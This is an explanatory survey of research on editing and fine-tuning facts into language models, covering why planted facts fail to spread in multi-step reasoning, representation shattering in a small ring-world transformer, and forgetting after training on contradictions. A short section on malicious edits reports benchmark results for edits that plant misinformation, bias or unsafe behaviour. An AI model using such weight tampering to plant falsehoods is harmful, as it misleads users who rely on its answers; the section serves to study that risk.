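Another explanation concerns the order in which a model computes things. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge between the two steps.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced these steps in unedited models. They copied the activations for a token into a second prompt that makes the model describe what they represent. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at about layer 9 on average and the final answer at about layer 13 or 14. When the model could state both facts separately but failed to combine them, the averages were layers 12 and 17.

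If a model identifies the bridge entity late, the remaining layers may not hold the second fact. To test this, Biran and colleagues copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there, which gave it more layers to work with. This could repair between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as repaired if any pair worked.

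An edit can have the same problem. If an editor writes "Rome is in France" into a late layer, the model can still say "France", but the layers that would look up France's capital may already have run.

He and colleagues tested this by making ROME edits at different depths of the 28-layer model GPT-J. Their questions came from *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark of multi-step questions. For "Which country is the tallest building in the world in?", a first-step edit might make the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, and a second-step edit might move the Burj Khalifa to Spain. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the edited fact alone and about the two steps combined.

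| Edited layer | First-step edit: fact alone | First-step edit: both steps | Second-step edit: fact alone | Second-step edit: both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

Late edits are also weaker, since the model often fails to recall the edited fact when the question is rephrased. To allow for this, we can divide the two-step score by the score for the fact alone. From layer 5 to layer 20, this ratio falls from 31% to 10% for first-step edits and rises from 5% to 36% for second-step edits. Weak edits alone would not produce these opposite trends, but we would expect them if first-step facts have to be stored early and second-step facts late.

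He and colleagues wrote each fact into six layers, because nobody knows in advance which reasoning step will use it. The average score on two-step questions rose to 31.6%, about twice the score from a single edit at layer 5. But on a test of neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same, the score fell from 76% to 17%.

### A fact the model can state but not use

Shi's experiments separate the effect of editing from the difficulty that models already have with two-step questions. They cover 213 questions from MQuAKE in which the planted fact is the first step and the second is something the model already knows. After fine-tuning, three models recalled the planted fact at least 97% of the time, but each correctly answered about 30% of the two-step questions. With their original facts, the same models correctly answered 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best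 of the three at 54%, planting the fact lowered the score by about 24 percentage points. Before the edit, it was already 46 points short of a perfect score.

The model can still do the second step. Shi replaced the activations at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lipnitskaya" with those the model produces when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. This raised the scores of Qwen2.5-7B models trained in various ways from 21–28% to 54–55% on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions. Inserting activations for the old country or an unrelated one gave scores of at most 20%. Fine-tuning seems to teach the model to say the new country's name without changing what the phrase represents in the network's middle layers.

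Shi then added a training term that pulls the phrase's activations towards those for the new country. With this term, the three models correctly answered 62% to 71% of the two-step questions, more than they did with their original knowledge. The training included no two-step questions.

A new fact that contradicts nothing the model has learned can fail to spread just as badly as a false one. Shi also tested facts about invented people, such as which bridge a fictional engineer works at. After fine-tuning on these facts, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 17% of questions such as which city the engineer's bridge is in, compared with 67% when the question named the bridge.

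Ordinary fine-tuning on a falsehood also affects a model's other answers. After fine-tuning on one false fact, Qwen2.5-7B kept only 42% of its correct answers to questions about the same relation for other subjects, such as other people's citizenship, and 83% of its correct answers to unrelated questions.

### Malicious edits

The gap between stating a fact and reasoning from it also limits what an attacker can achieve. In May 2026, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, brought together tests of edits that plant misinformation, bias or unsafe behaviour. These are Llama3-8B's results on MQuAKE's false facts, in per cent:

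| Editing method | Planted fact recalled | Single steps correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 59.4 | 21.0 |
| MEMIT | 92.0 | 56.7 | 16.1 |
| IKE (fact in the prompt) | 55.9 | 38.8 | 30.1 |
| WISE | 100 | 59.6 | 47.9 |

ROME planted every falsehood, but the final score was only about five points higher than before the edits. PokeMQA, a method designed for multi-step questions, places facts in the prompt. It worked much better, getting about 70% of final answers right with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's score fell to 46% when all the benchmark's edits were applied at once.

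Edits that reflect real changes spread better than false ones in these tests. After edits with ROME, Llama3-8B got 46% of final answers right for real changes and 21% for false facts. Mao and colleagues suggest that models integrate plausible facts more easily. But 76% of the questions about real changes take only two steps, compared with 38% of those about false facts, so the number of steps could also explain some of the gap.

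The edits had little effect on general test scores. After five ROME edits that inserted false facts, Llama3-8B's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 62.2% to 61.1%, and its score on school mathematics did not change. But on a separate set of single-step edits, ROME scored only 42% on locality, which measures how well an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged.

### The model, the method or the test?

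One reason an edit stays contained is that the model has difficulty combining two facts without writing out the steps, which Biran and colleagues and Shi both found in unedited models. This difficulty limits what an ordinary edit can achieve, so two-step scores after an edit should be compared with the model's two-step score on its original facts, not with 100%.

The form of the test also explains much of the failure, since most of the experiments above require an immediate answer. In MQuAKE's experiments on GPT-J, letting the edited model write out its reasoning raised its scores substantially, because it could state the planted fact and then read it back from its own text. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put the planted fact in the prompt with five worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-J then scored 82% on MQuAKE's false facts, compared with 18% with ROME. On RippleEdits,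 though, the same approach scored 47.5% and ROME 48.4%. The worked examples came from MQuAKE, so they probably helped partly by matching its style of question.

Accuracy also depends on which step the edit changes. When the planted fact is the last step, the correct answer is the word the model was trained to say, and fine-tuned models are right 81% to 89% of the time in Shi's tests. AlphaEdit shows the reverse pattern, and models edited with it are right about half the time when the planted fact comes first and the second step is old knowledge, but at most 12% of the time when only the second step is edited.

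Some of the marking is also wrong. MQuAKE's usual sample has 3,000 cases, and researchers often load all their edits together. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in 998 of those cases, an edit from another case makes the listed answer incorrect, so a model that reasoned perfectly from all the planted facts would be marked wrong.

Whether a falsehood stays contained depends most on the editing method. Shi's extra training term made planted facts usable without changing the questions, and training on many documents that assert a falsehood can also spread it more deeply. Other training instead damages the model's knowledge of connected facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, fine-tuned four recent models on swapped facts, such as Lyon as the capital of France. They then followed chains of facts in which each fact shares a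 person, place or thing with the next. In Qwen3.5-9B, 94% of previously correct answers one link away became wrong, as did 75% of those five links away. A few of the nearest changes may follow from the edit, but hardly any at five links can.

Those figures look like disorderly spread, but they don't show that contradiction caused it. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the training with true facts instead of false ones. They also marked answers by exact match, allowing for alternative names, so a change in wording could count as an error. When they made the model keep its original answers for a small set of popular facts, average losses fell from 80% to 68%, although the training still taught the same falsehoods.

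## Breaking a ring of related facts in a small transformer

With real facts such as capitals, it is hard to say exactly which other facts an edit should change. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, avoided this problem by inventing a world and specifying every fact in it. They trained a small transformer on that world, planted one false fact at a time, and checked the model's answers to questions unrelated to that fact. Most of the false facts ruined those answers. But edits that corrected a mistake also did damage, so we can't simply attribute the damage to the contradiction.

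### Three rings

The invented world has 2,048 entities, which are numbers. Nishi and colleagues arranged all of them in each of three rings, in a different random order each time. Every ring has eight relations, which give the entity one, two, three or four steps away in either direction. The three rings together have 24 relations, so there are 2,048 × 24 = 49,152 facts. The facts on one ring constrain each other. If 7 comes right after 12 and 300 comes right after 7, then 300 must be two steps after 12.

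The training texts were 100 million random walks through these facts. The model had two layers and represented each token with 24 numbers. The texts left out some facts that follow from others, such as the reverse of a step. The model still got 94% to 99% of these right, about the same as for facts it had seen. It also got 79% to 94% right when it had to combine two relations in a way missing from the texts, so it had done more than memorize the facts in them.

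Nishi and colleagues also found the rings in the model's activations. They recorded activations for different entities with the same relation, then projected them into fewer dimensions with Isomap, which preserves distances along a curved surface. The entities formed a ring in the correct order. The same method gives rings for the months and the days of the week in Llama-3.1-405B, a large commercial model.

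The three orders are independent, so an edit to one ring should not change any facts on the other two. The correct result on the edited ring is less clear. If the entity after A changes from B to C, B and C may have swapped places, or B may have moved somewhere else. But a swap would alter at most 32 of that ring's 16,384 facts, or about 0.2%, so much larger losses count as disorderly spread.

### Edit distance and distortion

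The edit distance is the number of steps on the ring between the old answer and the new one. If a ring runs A, B, C, D, the original answer to "What comes after A?" is B. Changing that answer to C is an edit of distance 1, and changing it to D is one of distance 2.

To measure what an edit does inside the model, Nishi and colleagues compute the distance between the representations of every pair of entities. They put these distances in a matrix D, once before the edit and once after it. The distortion is

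R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.

Suppose three entities have distances of 3 (A to B), 4 (A to C) and 5 (B to C). Each distance appears twice in the matrix, so the size of D_before is √(2 × (9 + 16 + 25)) = 10. If an edit moves C away, so that A to C becomes 7 and B to C becomes 9, the distances change by 0, 3 and 4. The size of the change is √(2 × (0 + 9 + 16)) ≈ 7.1, so R is about 7.1 / 10 = 0.71.

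R also measures changes that leave the shape intact. If A and B swap places, the triangle looks the same but R is 0.2. Nishi and colleagues intended this, because each entity has its own place on the ring. But if every distance doubles, R is 1, even though the entities are still in the right order. A high R means the representations have changed a lot, but we need to look at the model's answers to know whether the change did harm.

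### The cost of one false fact

Nishi and colleagues used ROME to make 25 false edits at each distance, editing the rings in turn. They gave ROME facts from a second ring as examples of what to preserve, and nothing from the third. The table shows the average percentage-point change in accuracy on facts from the training texts, and the average distortion on the third ring.

| Edit distance | Edited ring | Protected ring | Third ring | R, third ring |
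|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −1.8 | 1.84 |
| 2 | −67.0 | −66.7 | −67.0 | 21.89 |
| 3 | −77.1 | −75.5 | −76.1 | 26.52 |
| 4 | −77.9 | −75.4 | −77.9 | 28.68 |

(The paper gives no unit for its averages of R. As plain ratios, they would mean that distances grew about twentyfold after a two-step edit. As percentages, they would mean a change of about a fifth. The jump between one step and two is equally steep either way.)

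Accuracy started at 94% to 99%, so a single false fact two steps from the truth left the model wrong about most of its world. Single edits to real models rarely cause disorderly spread on this scale. Accuracy fell as much on the third ring as on the edited one, although the planted fact has no consequences there.

Logical contradiction alone can't explain the effect of distance. Exactly one entity comes after A in a ring, so "C comes after A" contradicts "B comes after A" just as much as "D comes after A" does. If the contradiction alone caused the harm, the one-step edits should have been as harmful as the others, but they lowered performance by only about two points.

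The way ROME works explains this better. In this experiment, its search for a new value stopped as soon as the model's answer changed. An entity next to the old answer on the ring has a similar representation, so a small correction is probably enough. A more distant entity needs a larger correction, part of which affects other facts. The sudden jump at two steps may be a threshold effect. An answer stays right as long as its representation is nearer to the correct entity than to any other, so answers can survive a small shift, but a slightly larger one can make many of them wrong at once.

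### Correcting a mistake also does damage

After training, the model still got between 0.6% and 6.3% of the facts wrong, depending on the ring. Nishi and colleagues used ROME to correct these mistakes one at a time. Each correction contradicts the model's old answer to one question but agrees with the rest of the ring, so it should make the model's knowledge more consistent. Even so, average accuracy fell by about 22 points on all three rings.

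The effects varied widely around the average. Some corrections left the rings intact and others destroyed them, and R accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.905). Nishi and colleagues regard this, along with the effect of distance, as good evidence that shattered representations cause the wrong answers, though they don't claim to have proved it. The correlation by itself is weak evidence because the model computes its answers from these same activations, so distortion and wrong answers could be two measurements of the same damage.

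The corrections show that an edit can do serious harm without planting a falsehood. They are an imperfect control, though, because the paper reports one average for all of them instead of a figure for each distance. A wrong answer could be hundreds of steps from the right one, so correcting it could take a large change. A fair comparison would match true and false edits by distance.

The tests of newer editors come closer to separating the two causes. These are the changes in accuracy on the third ring, again in percentage points:

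| Editor | Correction | False, distance 1 | False, distance 2 | False, distance 3 | False, distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.8 | −1.8 | −67.0 | −76.1 | −77.9 |
| MEMIT | −6.5 | −1.2 | −51.9 | −64.0 | −70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.8 | −0.9 | −47.5 | −59.6 | −66.1 |
| PMET | −2.0 | −1.0 | −43.4 | −44.3 | −52.7 |

PMET, a relative of MEMIT, reduced the damage from a correction by a factor of about eleven, but reduced the damage from a four-step falsehood by only about a third. So most of the damage from corrections came from the editor, but a better editor did not make the more distant falsehoods safe. This is the strongest evidence in the experiment that the content of an edit matters. The damage seems to depend on how far the content is from what the model has learned, since one-step falsehoods were harmless with every editor.

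Nishi and colleagues also say that distortion increases with edit distance for all four methods. It does between distances of one and two, but the evidence is weaker beyond that. With PMET, R on the third ring was 6.14, 5.75 and 6.31 at distances of two, three and four. The loss of accuracy grew from 43 to 53 points over the same range, so R doesn't capture all of the damage.

### Which version of ROME?

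The mismatched keys that Gupta and colleagues found in ROME's original code are an unlikely explanation for the broken rings. Nishi and colleagues wrote their own version of ROME for the small model, and the formula in their appendix uses the averaged key everywhere, so their code doesn't have this fault if it follows the formula. The other three editors also produced the same pattern.

The fault could have affected a smaller test on a real model, in which Nishi and colleagues used ROME to move cities to other countries in GPT-2-XL, with statements such as "Paris is a city in the country of Spain". After this edit, the representations of all 25 cities and five countries in the test collapsed inward. But a one-word subject at the start of a prompt triggers the fault in GPT-2-XL, and the appendix does not identify the ROME code used. Distance also had a modest effect. For each city, they compared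 a move to the country closest to the old one in the model's representations with a move to the farthest, which gave an R about 15% higher on average.

### The months of the year in Llama 3

The main test on a real model used Llama 3 8B Instruct, in which the months form a ring. The prompts had the form "January is followed eight months later by the month of", and the right answer in this example is September. A one-step edit changed the answer to August, a two-step edit to July, and a three-step edit to June. Twelve starting months and three intervals (eight, nine and ten months) gave 36 edits for each distance. Nishi and colleagues applied all 36 to the same model with MEMIT, four at a time, and then tested it on MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of the MMLU exam.

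The ring of months became more distorted and the exam score fell as the edit distance increased. The number of edits can't explain this trend because it was the same at each distance. The result supports the idea that larger changes do more harm in real models too. But it is the combined effect of 36 edits, and the decline was gradual, unlike the sudden breakdown that one edit caused in the small transformer.

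The test had no matched control in which the same 36 prompts kept their true answers, so we can't tell how much MEMIT would have lowered the score even with true answers. Also, the planted answers at distance 1 would all be correct if "eight months later" meant seven months later, "nine" meant eight, and "ten" meant nine. The model might therefore have learned something odd about numbers as well as months, which would lower its score on an exam that includes arithmetic.

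Nishi and colleagues repeated the month edits in Mamba 2.8B, a language model that is not a transformer. Its ring of months also became more distorted as distance increased. They did not measure its exam performance, because this version of Mamba had not been trained to follow instructions.

### Facts that share the same weights

Nishi and colleagues suggest that a planted fact about one ring damages the other two because the same weights store many facts.

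In their small model the sharing must be extreme. It is based on nanoGPT, a simple open-source transformer whose feed-forward blocks are normally four times as wide as its token representations. With those proportions, the matrix that ROME edits has 24 × 96 = 2,304 weights for the world's 49,152 facts. Each key has 96 numbers, so at most 96 keys can be at right angles to each other, and there are 2,048 entities. Two random directions in 96 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.1, compared with about 0.008 in GPT-J, whose keys have 16,384 numbers. The comparison is rough, because real keys aren't random and ROME corrects for some of the overlap, but it suggests that one edit will disturb far more unrelated facts in the small model than in a normal one.

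Facts share storage in larger models too. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap between stored facts and found some in every layer of every model they studied, though it weakened as models got larger. Some pairs of facts overlapped in several models, even ones with different designs and training texts, and the facts in these pairs were closely related. For example, after an edit that made French the native language of the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky, the model also gave French for Vladimir Bukovsky. Mayakovsky's native language implies nothing about Bukovsky's, but the model stores the two facts in similar ways.

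A different account is that a shift of a given size distorts a model's activations most in the directions where they normally vary least. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the activations vary over 100 million times as much in the strongest direction as in the weakest. For example, a shift of 0.01 is negligible in a direction where activations normally vary by 10, but it is ten times the usual signal in a direction where they vary by 0.001. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the edit is true, so a correction and a falsehood that shift the activations equally cause the same distortion.

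It is harder to explain how this would produce wrong answers. Ren and colleagues do not assume that the weak directions carry anything important, and Zhang and colleagues found that noise did much more harm when applied to the strongest patterns in the weights. Ren and colleagues studied activations rather than weights, but the two papers together make it doubtful that weak directions fully explain the wrong answers.

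If shared storage is the main reason the rings broke, a network with more capacity should confine the damage better. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) ran a relevant experiment in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*. They invented a world of 200 entities and 50 relations, linked at random rather than in rings, and trained GPT-2-style networks with 6, 12 and 24 layers on it. Then they used ROME to replace the object of a fact with a new entity.

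Other facts with the same relation survived in at least 99% of cases, but the models kept only 17% to 57% of facts about the edited subject. In a second version of the world, where a few entities have a large share of the links, edits to those entities did the most damage. Edits that changed the subject's representation more also tended to do more damage, as we would expect from the ring experiment, but this relationship disappeared in one of the six models.

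A contradiction planted with the same editor badly damaged most of one artificial world, but in another the damage was largely limited to the edited subject. The second world was tested in larger networks and had no rings, but the two worlds differ in too many ways to say which of these explains the contrast. Training a wider transformer on the ring world would help settle this.

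## Fine-tuning on facts that contradict what was learned before

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, fine-tuned models on contradictions and, as a matched control, on harmless new facts. GPT-2-small retained about 93% of a set of unrelated facts after fine-tuning on 1,000 new ones, but only 18% after fine-tuning on 1,000 contradictions. They concluded that contradictions are "catastrophically destructive" to a model's knowledge.

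### Old facts, new facts and contradictions

The experiments used three older models: GPT-2-small (124 million weights), GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). Each model first learned 2,000 facts from CounterFact, which the researchers tracked from then on. It then learned 1,000 new facts that did not conflict with the first set. Finally, it learned 10, 100 or 1,000 statements that contradicted facts in the second set. For example, a model that had learned that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French might now learn that it is English. The contradictions were unrelated to the 2,000 tracked facts, so any loss of those facts is disorderly spread.

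These are the results for GPT-2-small when the researchers trained all of its weights:

| Last stage of training | Tracked facts still correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 new facts | about 93 |
| 10 contradictions | 10.7 |
| 100 contradictions | 23.8 |
| 1,000 contradictions | 18.2 |

The model learned at least 99% of the contradictions in each case. The larger models showed the same contrast between new facts and contradictions.

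Training on ten contradictions is the closest this study comes to planting a single one, and it did the most damage. That is odd, because if each contradiction did its own damage, 1,000 should do far more than ten. Clemente and colleagues report no run with ten harmless facts, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from training on a tiny set of sentences until the model has learned them. They also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) that they had picked for teaching 10,000 facts. Shi's fine-tuning on a single false fact did much less damage to Qwen2.5-7B's unrelated answers.

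The comparison at 1,000 statements is much fairer because both sides have the same number. The contradictions came after an extra stage of training, but that stage caused a drop of only about seven points when the facts were harmless.

### Stubborn and plastic neurons

Clemente and colleagues also tried to protect the old facts by training only part of the network. They treated each output of an attention or feed-forward matrix as a neuron, and added up its gradients over earlier training to estimate how much that training had used it. They called the neurons with the highest totals stubborn and those with the lowest totals plastic. A third group, the specific neurons, had large gradients for the new statements but were not stubborn. In each run they trained one group and froze everything else.

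This worked well for harmless facts. When only plastic neurons could change, GPT-2-small kept more than 98% of the tracked facts, though it needed more neurons to learn the new ones. Specific neurons learned new facts more efficiently, with an acceptable loss of old ones. In another test, the researchers identified the neurons that were most active while a model learned 10,000 facts, then trained only those neurons in a fresh copy on different facts. The copy learned nearly all the new facts when 8,000 of these neurons were trained, but only about 40% when 8,000 little-used neurons were trained instead. This helps explain why it is hard to store new facts in neurons that old facts don't use.

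Choosing which neurons to train helped much less when the new facts contradicted what the model had learned before. The table shows GPT-2-small's scores, in per cent, with 8,000 trainable neurons, about a tenth of the total.

| Neurons trained | 10 contradictions: old facts kept | 10: learned | 100: old facts kept | 100: learned | 1,000: old facts kept | 1,000: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
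| All | 10.7 | 100 | 23.8 | 99.8 | 18.2 | 99.1 |
| Stubborn | 62.2 | 97.2 | 53.0 | 93.6 | 20.0 | 99.5 |
| Specific | 63.8 | 96.4 | 53.1 | 76.0 | 24.0 | 99.3 |
| Plastic | 90.9 | 2.0 | 43.3 | 5.9 | 21.8 | 28.3 |

Updating plastic neurons with ten contradictions appears to preserve the old facts, but only because the model learned almost none of the contradictions. Similarly, ROME kept 89% of the old facts but planted only 24% of the contradictions.

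Two of these results count against the idea that the contradictions themselves spread. With ten contradictions, training only the stubborn neurons instead of the whole network raised retention of old facts from 11% to 62%, although the model learned nearly as many of the contradictions. With 100 contradictions and only the plastic neurons trained, the model learned 6% of the contradictions but lost more than half of the old facts. Since it learned so few contradictions, the attempt to teach them must have caused the loss. GPT-2-XL also lost many old facts in runs where it failed to learn the contradictions.

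Later methods change a more carefully selected set of weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) adds memory layers to a model and updates only the slots most relevant to the new text. On factual questions, this caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning for the same amount of learning. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also found that such updates caused little forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

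### A larger change to the model

When Clemente and colleagues trained all the weights, they needed twice as many epochs (passes through the training data) to teach contradictions as to teach new facts. The extra training could have caused some of the forgetting. But they also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, with identical settings for both kinds of statement. The models then learned fewer of the contradictions than of the new facts, yet learning contradictions still made them forget far more old facts, so the number of epochs can't be the whole explanation.

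Equal training can still change a model by different amounts. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's answers on the new task, as measured by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the trained model is almost certain of the new answer, its divergence from the original model is about −ln p, where p is the probability the original gave to that answer. If p is 1 in 100 for a new fact, the divergence is about 4.6. For a statement that contradicts something the model has just learned very well, p might be 1 in 100,000, and the divergence would be about 11.5.

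On this account, contradictions do harm because they require a large change, so an equally improbable new fact should do as much harm. Other work fits this. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) gives evidence that more surprising text affects unrelated knowledge more. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies "confident conflicts" as a primary source of forgetting. These are tokens in the training text to which the model assigns a low probability while strongly predicting another. Many of them are specific names or errors in the data.

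The tracked facts may also have been unusually easy to lose. Clemente and colleagues had taught them to the model shortly before, in the same way as the facts they later contradicted. Training a model to reverse 1,000 recently learned answers might weaken other answers it learned in the same way, but have less effect on knowledge from its original training. The researchers did not track that older knowledge, so we can't tell from their results whether it was less affected.

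Model size probably matters too. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a small model trained on a large amount of text may be unable to store new information without overwriting the old. But GPT-J is almost 50 times as large as GPT-2-small and showed the same contrast, so limited capacity is unlikely to fully explain it. The same paper found that mixing in text from the original training greatly reduces forgetting, and Clemente and colleagues did not mix in any old facts.

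### New facts can hide old ones

Recent experiments show that learning new facts often makes a model less accurate on facts it already knew, although Clemente and colleagues' earlier results suggest that models can learn new facts with almost no loss. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model was tested on facts it already knew that were not in its training set. Its accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned new facts. Its accuracy did not fall this way when it was trained only on facts it already knew.

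Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found much larger losses in OLMo 2 1B, a more recent model with about a billion weights. They fine-tuned the model on facts that contradicted nothing and tracked its recall of 422 CounterFact facts, most of which it knew from its original training. One run used random details about invented people, and another used the makers of real products that the model didn't know. The table gives the percentage of tracked facts the model recalled.

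| New facts | Before | After 80 steps | After 400 steps | After 400 steps, with one direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 87 | 28 | 38 | 70 |
| Real products | 87 | 73 | 55 | 79 |

After 80 steps, the model had learned only 3% of the facts about invented people but had forgotten most of the tracked facts. GPT-2-small had also forgotten old facts without learning the new statements, so this result doesn't require a contradiction either.

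Palit and colleagues explain the loss with a simple model of memory. Each fact has a key, k, made up of a part μ that all facts share and a part e of its own:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e,

where α sets how much they share. When training corrects the errors on new facts, the internal state of every old fact moves by about −α times the average error. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the errors point the same way and their average is large. Every old fact then shifts towards the new answers. If the new answers come from the whole vocabulary, the errors mostly cancel, and the old facts fade slowly instead.

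The shift hides the old facts without erasing them. In a small transformer built to test this, recall of the old facts fell to 12%, but for 86% of them the right answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half of the vocabulary. In OLMo, the researchers removed the strongest single direction from the change to each weight matrix, which restored most of the lost facts, as the last column of the table shows. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. (The repair had a price, because recall of the facts about invented people fell from 90% to 40%.)

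This may be why 1,000 new facts did so little harm in GPT-2-small. They came from the same dataset as the tracked facts, so their answers were probably spread over the same vocabulary, which is the mild case in Palit and colleagues' account. With different new facts, the gap between their effect and that of contradictions might have been much smaller. But the account doesn't obviously explain why contradictions did so much more harm, since CounterFact's false answers are also ordinary cities, languages and professions.

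### Contradictions in a newer model

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on a current model. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest experiment in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B, one after another. Most of the facts conflict with general knowledge, and one was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught each fact either with one sentence repeated in two formats or with 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences.

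After learning the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 if it had learned from repeated sentences, and 46% if it had learned from varied examples. Both methods planted the same contradictions, so the 45-point difference must come from how the facts were taught. In a further test, O'Neill and colleagues varied how they taught an early fact and the ten facts that followed it. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the early one by about 38 points, while how the model had learned the early fact made no clear difference. They warn that repeated sentences also change the weights more, which may explain part of the effect.

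Here too, the old facts seem to have been partly hidden. When the model could no longer answer any question about a fact it had learned from repeated sentences, the sentence stating that fact typically still had 69% of the log-probability increase it had gained from training. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later.

The damage also went beyond the planted facts. After O'Neill and colleagues taught the model 20 of these facts with varied examples, its score on a set of general questions fell from 81% to 62%. They did not teach it 20 facts that didn't contradict what it had learned for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the drop was due to contradiction.

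### Recognising a contradiction before training

If contradictions do more harm than new facts, developers would want to catch them before training. Clemente and colleagues built a classifier that sorts statements into familiar, new and contradicting ones. They run each statement through GPT-2-small and compute the gradients that training on it would produce, without changing any weights. The classifier's inputs are summary statistics for the activations and gradients in each layer, such as their average, spread and extremes.

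It was right 99.5% of the time when the researchers had just taught the model the familiar facts, and 94.7% of the time when the model knew them from its original training. Gradients were more useful than activations in the first case, probably because a fact that a model has just learned thoroughly produces almost no gradient. In the second case, both were about equally useful.

A version of the classifier that used only output probabilities, without access to the model's internals, reached 98.3% on facts from the original training. Even four numbers, the probabilities of a statement's last three tokens and of the whole statement, were enough for 85%.

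These scores probably overstate how well the classifier recognises contradictions. The researchers had a language model write the new facts about invented people and places, such as "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan", while the contradicting statements were about real ones. So the classifier could tell the two groups apart largely by how strange the names are. True but obscure facts about real people would be a harder test, and closer to what a developer would find in new training data.

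## One surprising sentence and the unrelated answers it changes

In Clemente and colleagues' tests, the probabilities of a statement's last few tokens were often enough to recognise a contradiction before training. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Chen Sun and others at Google DeepMind trained models on one odd text at a time and found that a similar probability also predicts how far a statement will leak into unrelated answers after training.

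One text ended with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, a bright orange-red. After learning it, a model also gave vermilion as a colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. These answers don't follow from the claim about joy, so they count as disorderly spread, though the effect is far milder than the collapses after some single edits. The claim is more odd than false and hardly contradicts anything.

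### 1,320 texts and 12 keywords

The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, write most of the texts. Each ends with one of 12 keywords, three for each of four themes:

| Theme | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Colours | mauve, vermilion, purple |
| Places | Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada |
| Jobs | nutritionist, electrician, teacher |
| Foods | ramen, haggis, spaghetti |

Each keyword has 110 texts, ten of each of 11 kinds. The kinds range from true facts to scrambled words, and include dull stories, tall tales and false encyclopaedia entries. In one false entry, a compass measures the temperature of geysers and its needle points toward the nearest haggis.

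The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each odd text. Each training batch held eight texts, and the odd text was one of them in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. The other seven were ordinary material, either instructions with good answers or Wikipedia articles. The models came from three families, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and all are old and small by current standards.

### The priming score

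In psychology, priming is the effect of one experience on a person's response to a related one soon afterwards. The researchers use the word for a keyword that leaks into answers where it doesn't belong. They test each model on prompts that share the keyword's theme but have no logical link to the text, and compute

priming score = average over prompts of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt),

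where P is the probability that the model gives to the keyword as the next word. A score of 1 means that, on average, nothing changed. Here is an example for "vermilion" with invented numbers:

| Prompt | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour of sand is | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 300 |
| The colour of polluted water is | 0.001 | 0.2 | 200 |
| The colour of human skin is | 0.00001 | 0.007 | 700 |

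The priming score is (300 + 200 + 700) / 3 = 400. Skin contributes most, even though the model would still call skin vermilion less than 1% of the time. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's answers have changed. The researchers checked this by having models generate text, and the keyword did appear more often. In some cases it replaced an answer the model had been confident about, such as grey for sand.

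### Surprise predicts the leak

The researchers compared eight measurements available before training, including the text's length, its readability and how badly the model predicted it overall. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword where it appeared in the text. The lower this probability, the stronger the priming. Keywords with a probability above about 1 in 1,000 caused very little priming.

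This held in all three model families, with both kinds of ordinary training material, and when each keyword was analyzed separately. All 110 texts for "vermilion" share the same test prompts and the same starting probabilities, so the pattern can't come from dividing by a smaller number for some texts than for others.

The effect takes very little training to produce. When the odd text appeared only once every 20 batches, the link between surprise and priming was already clear after three appearances. Two odd texts from different themes, learned at the same time, each leaked about as much as one text did alone. In a system where anything follows from a contradiction, we might expect a second odd claim to increase the leaking. That didn't happen here, but this was only a first test with pairs.

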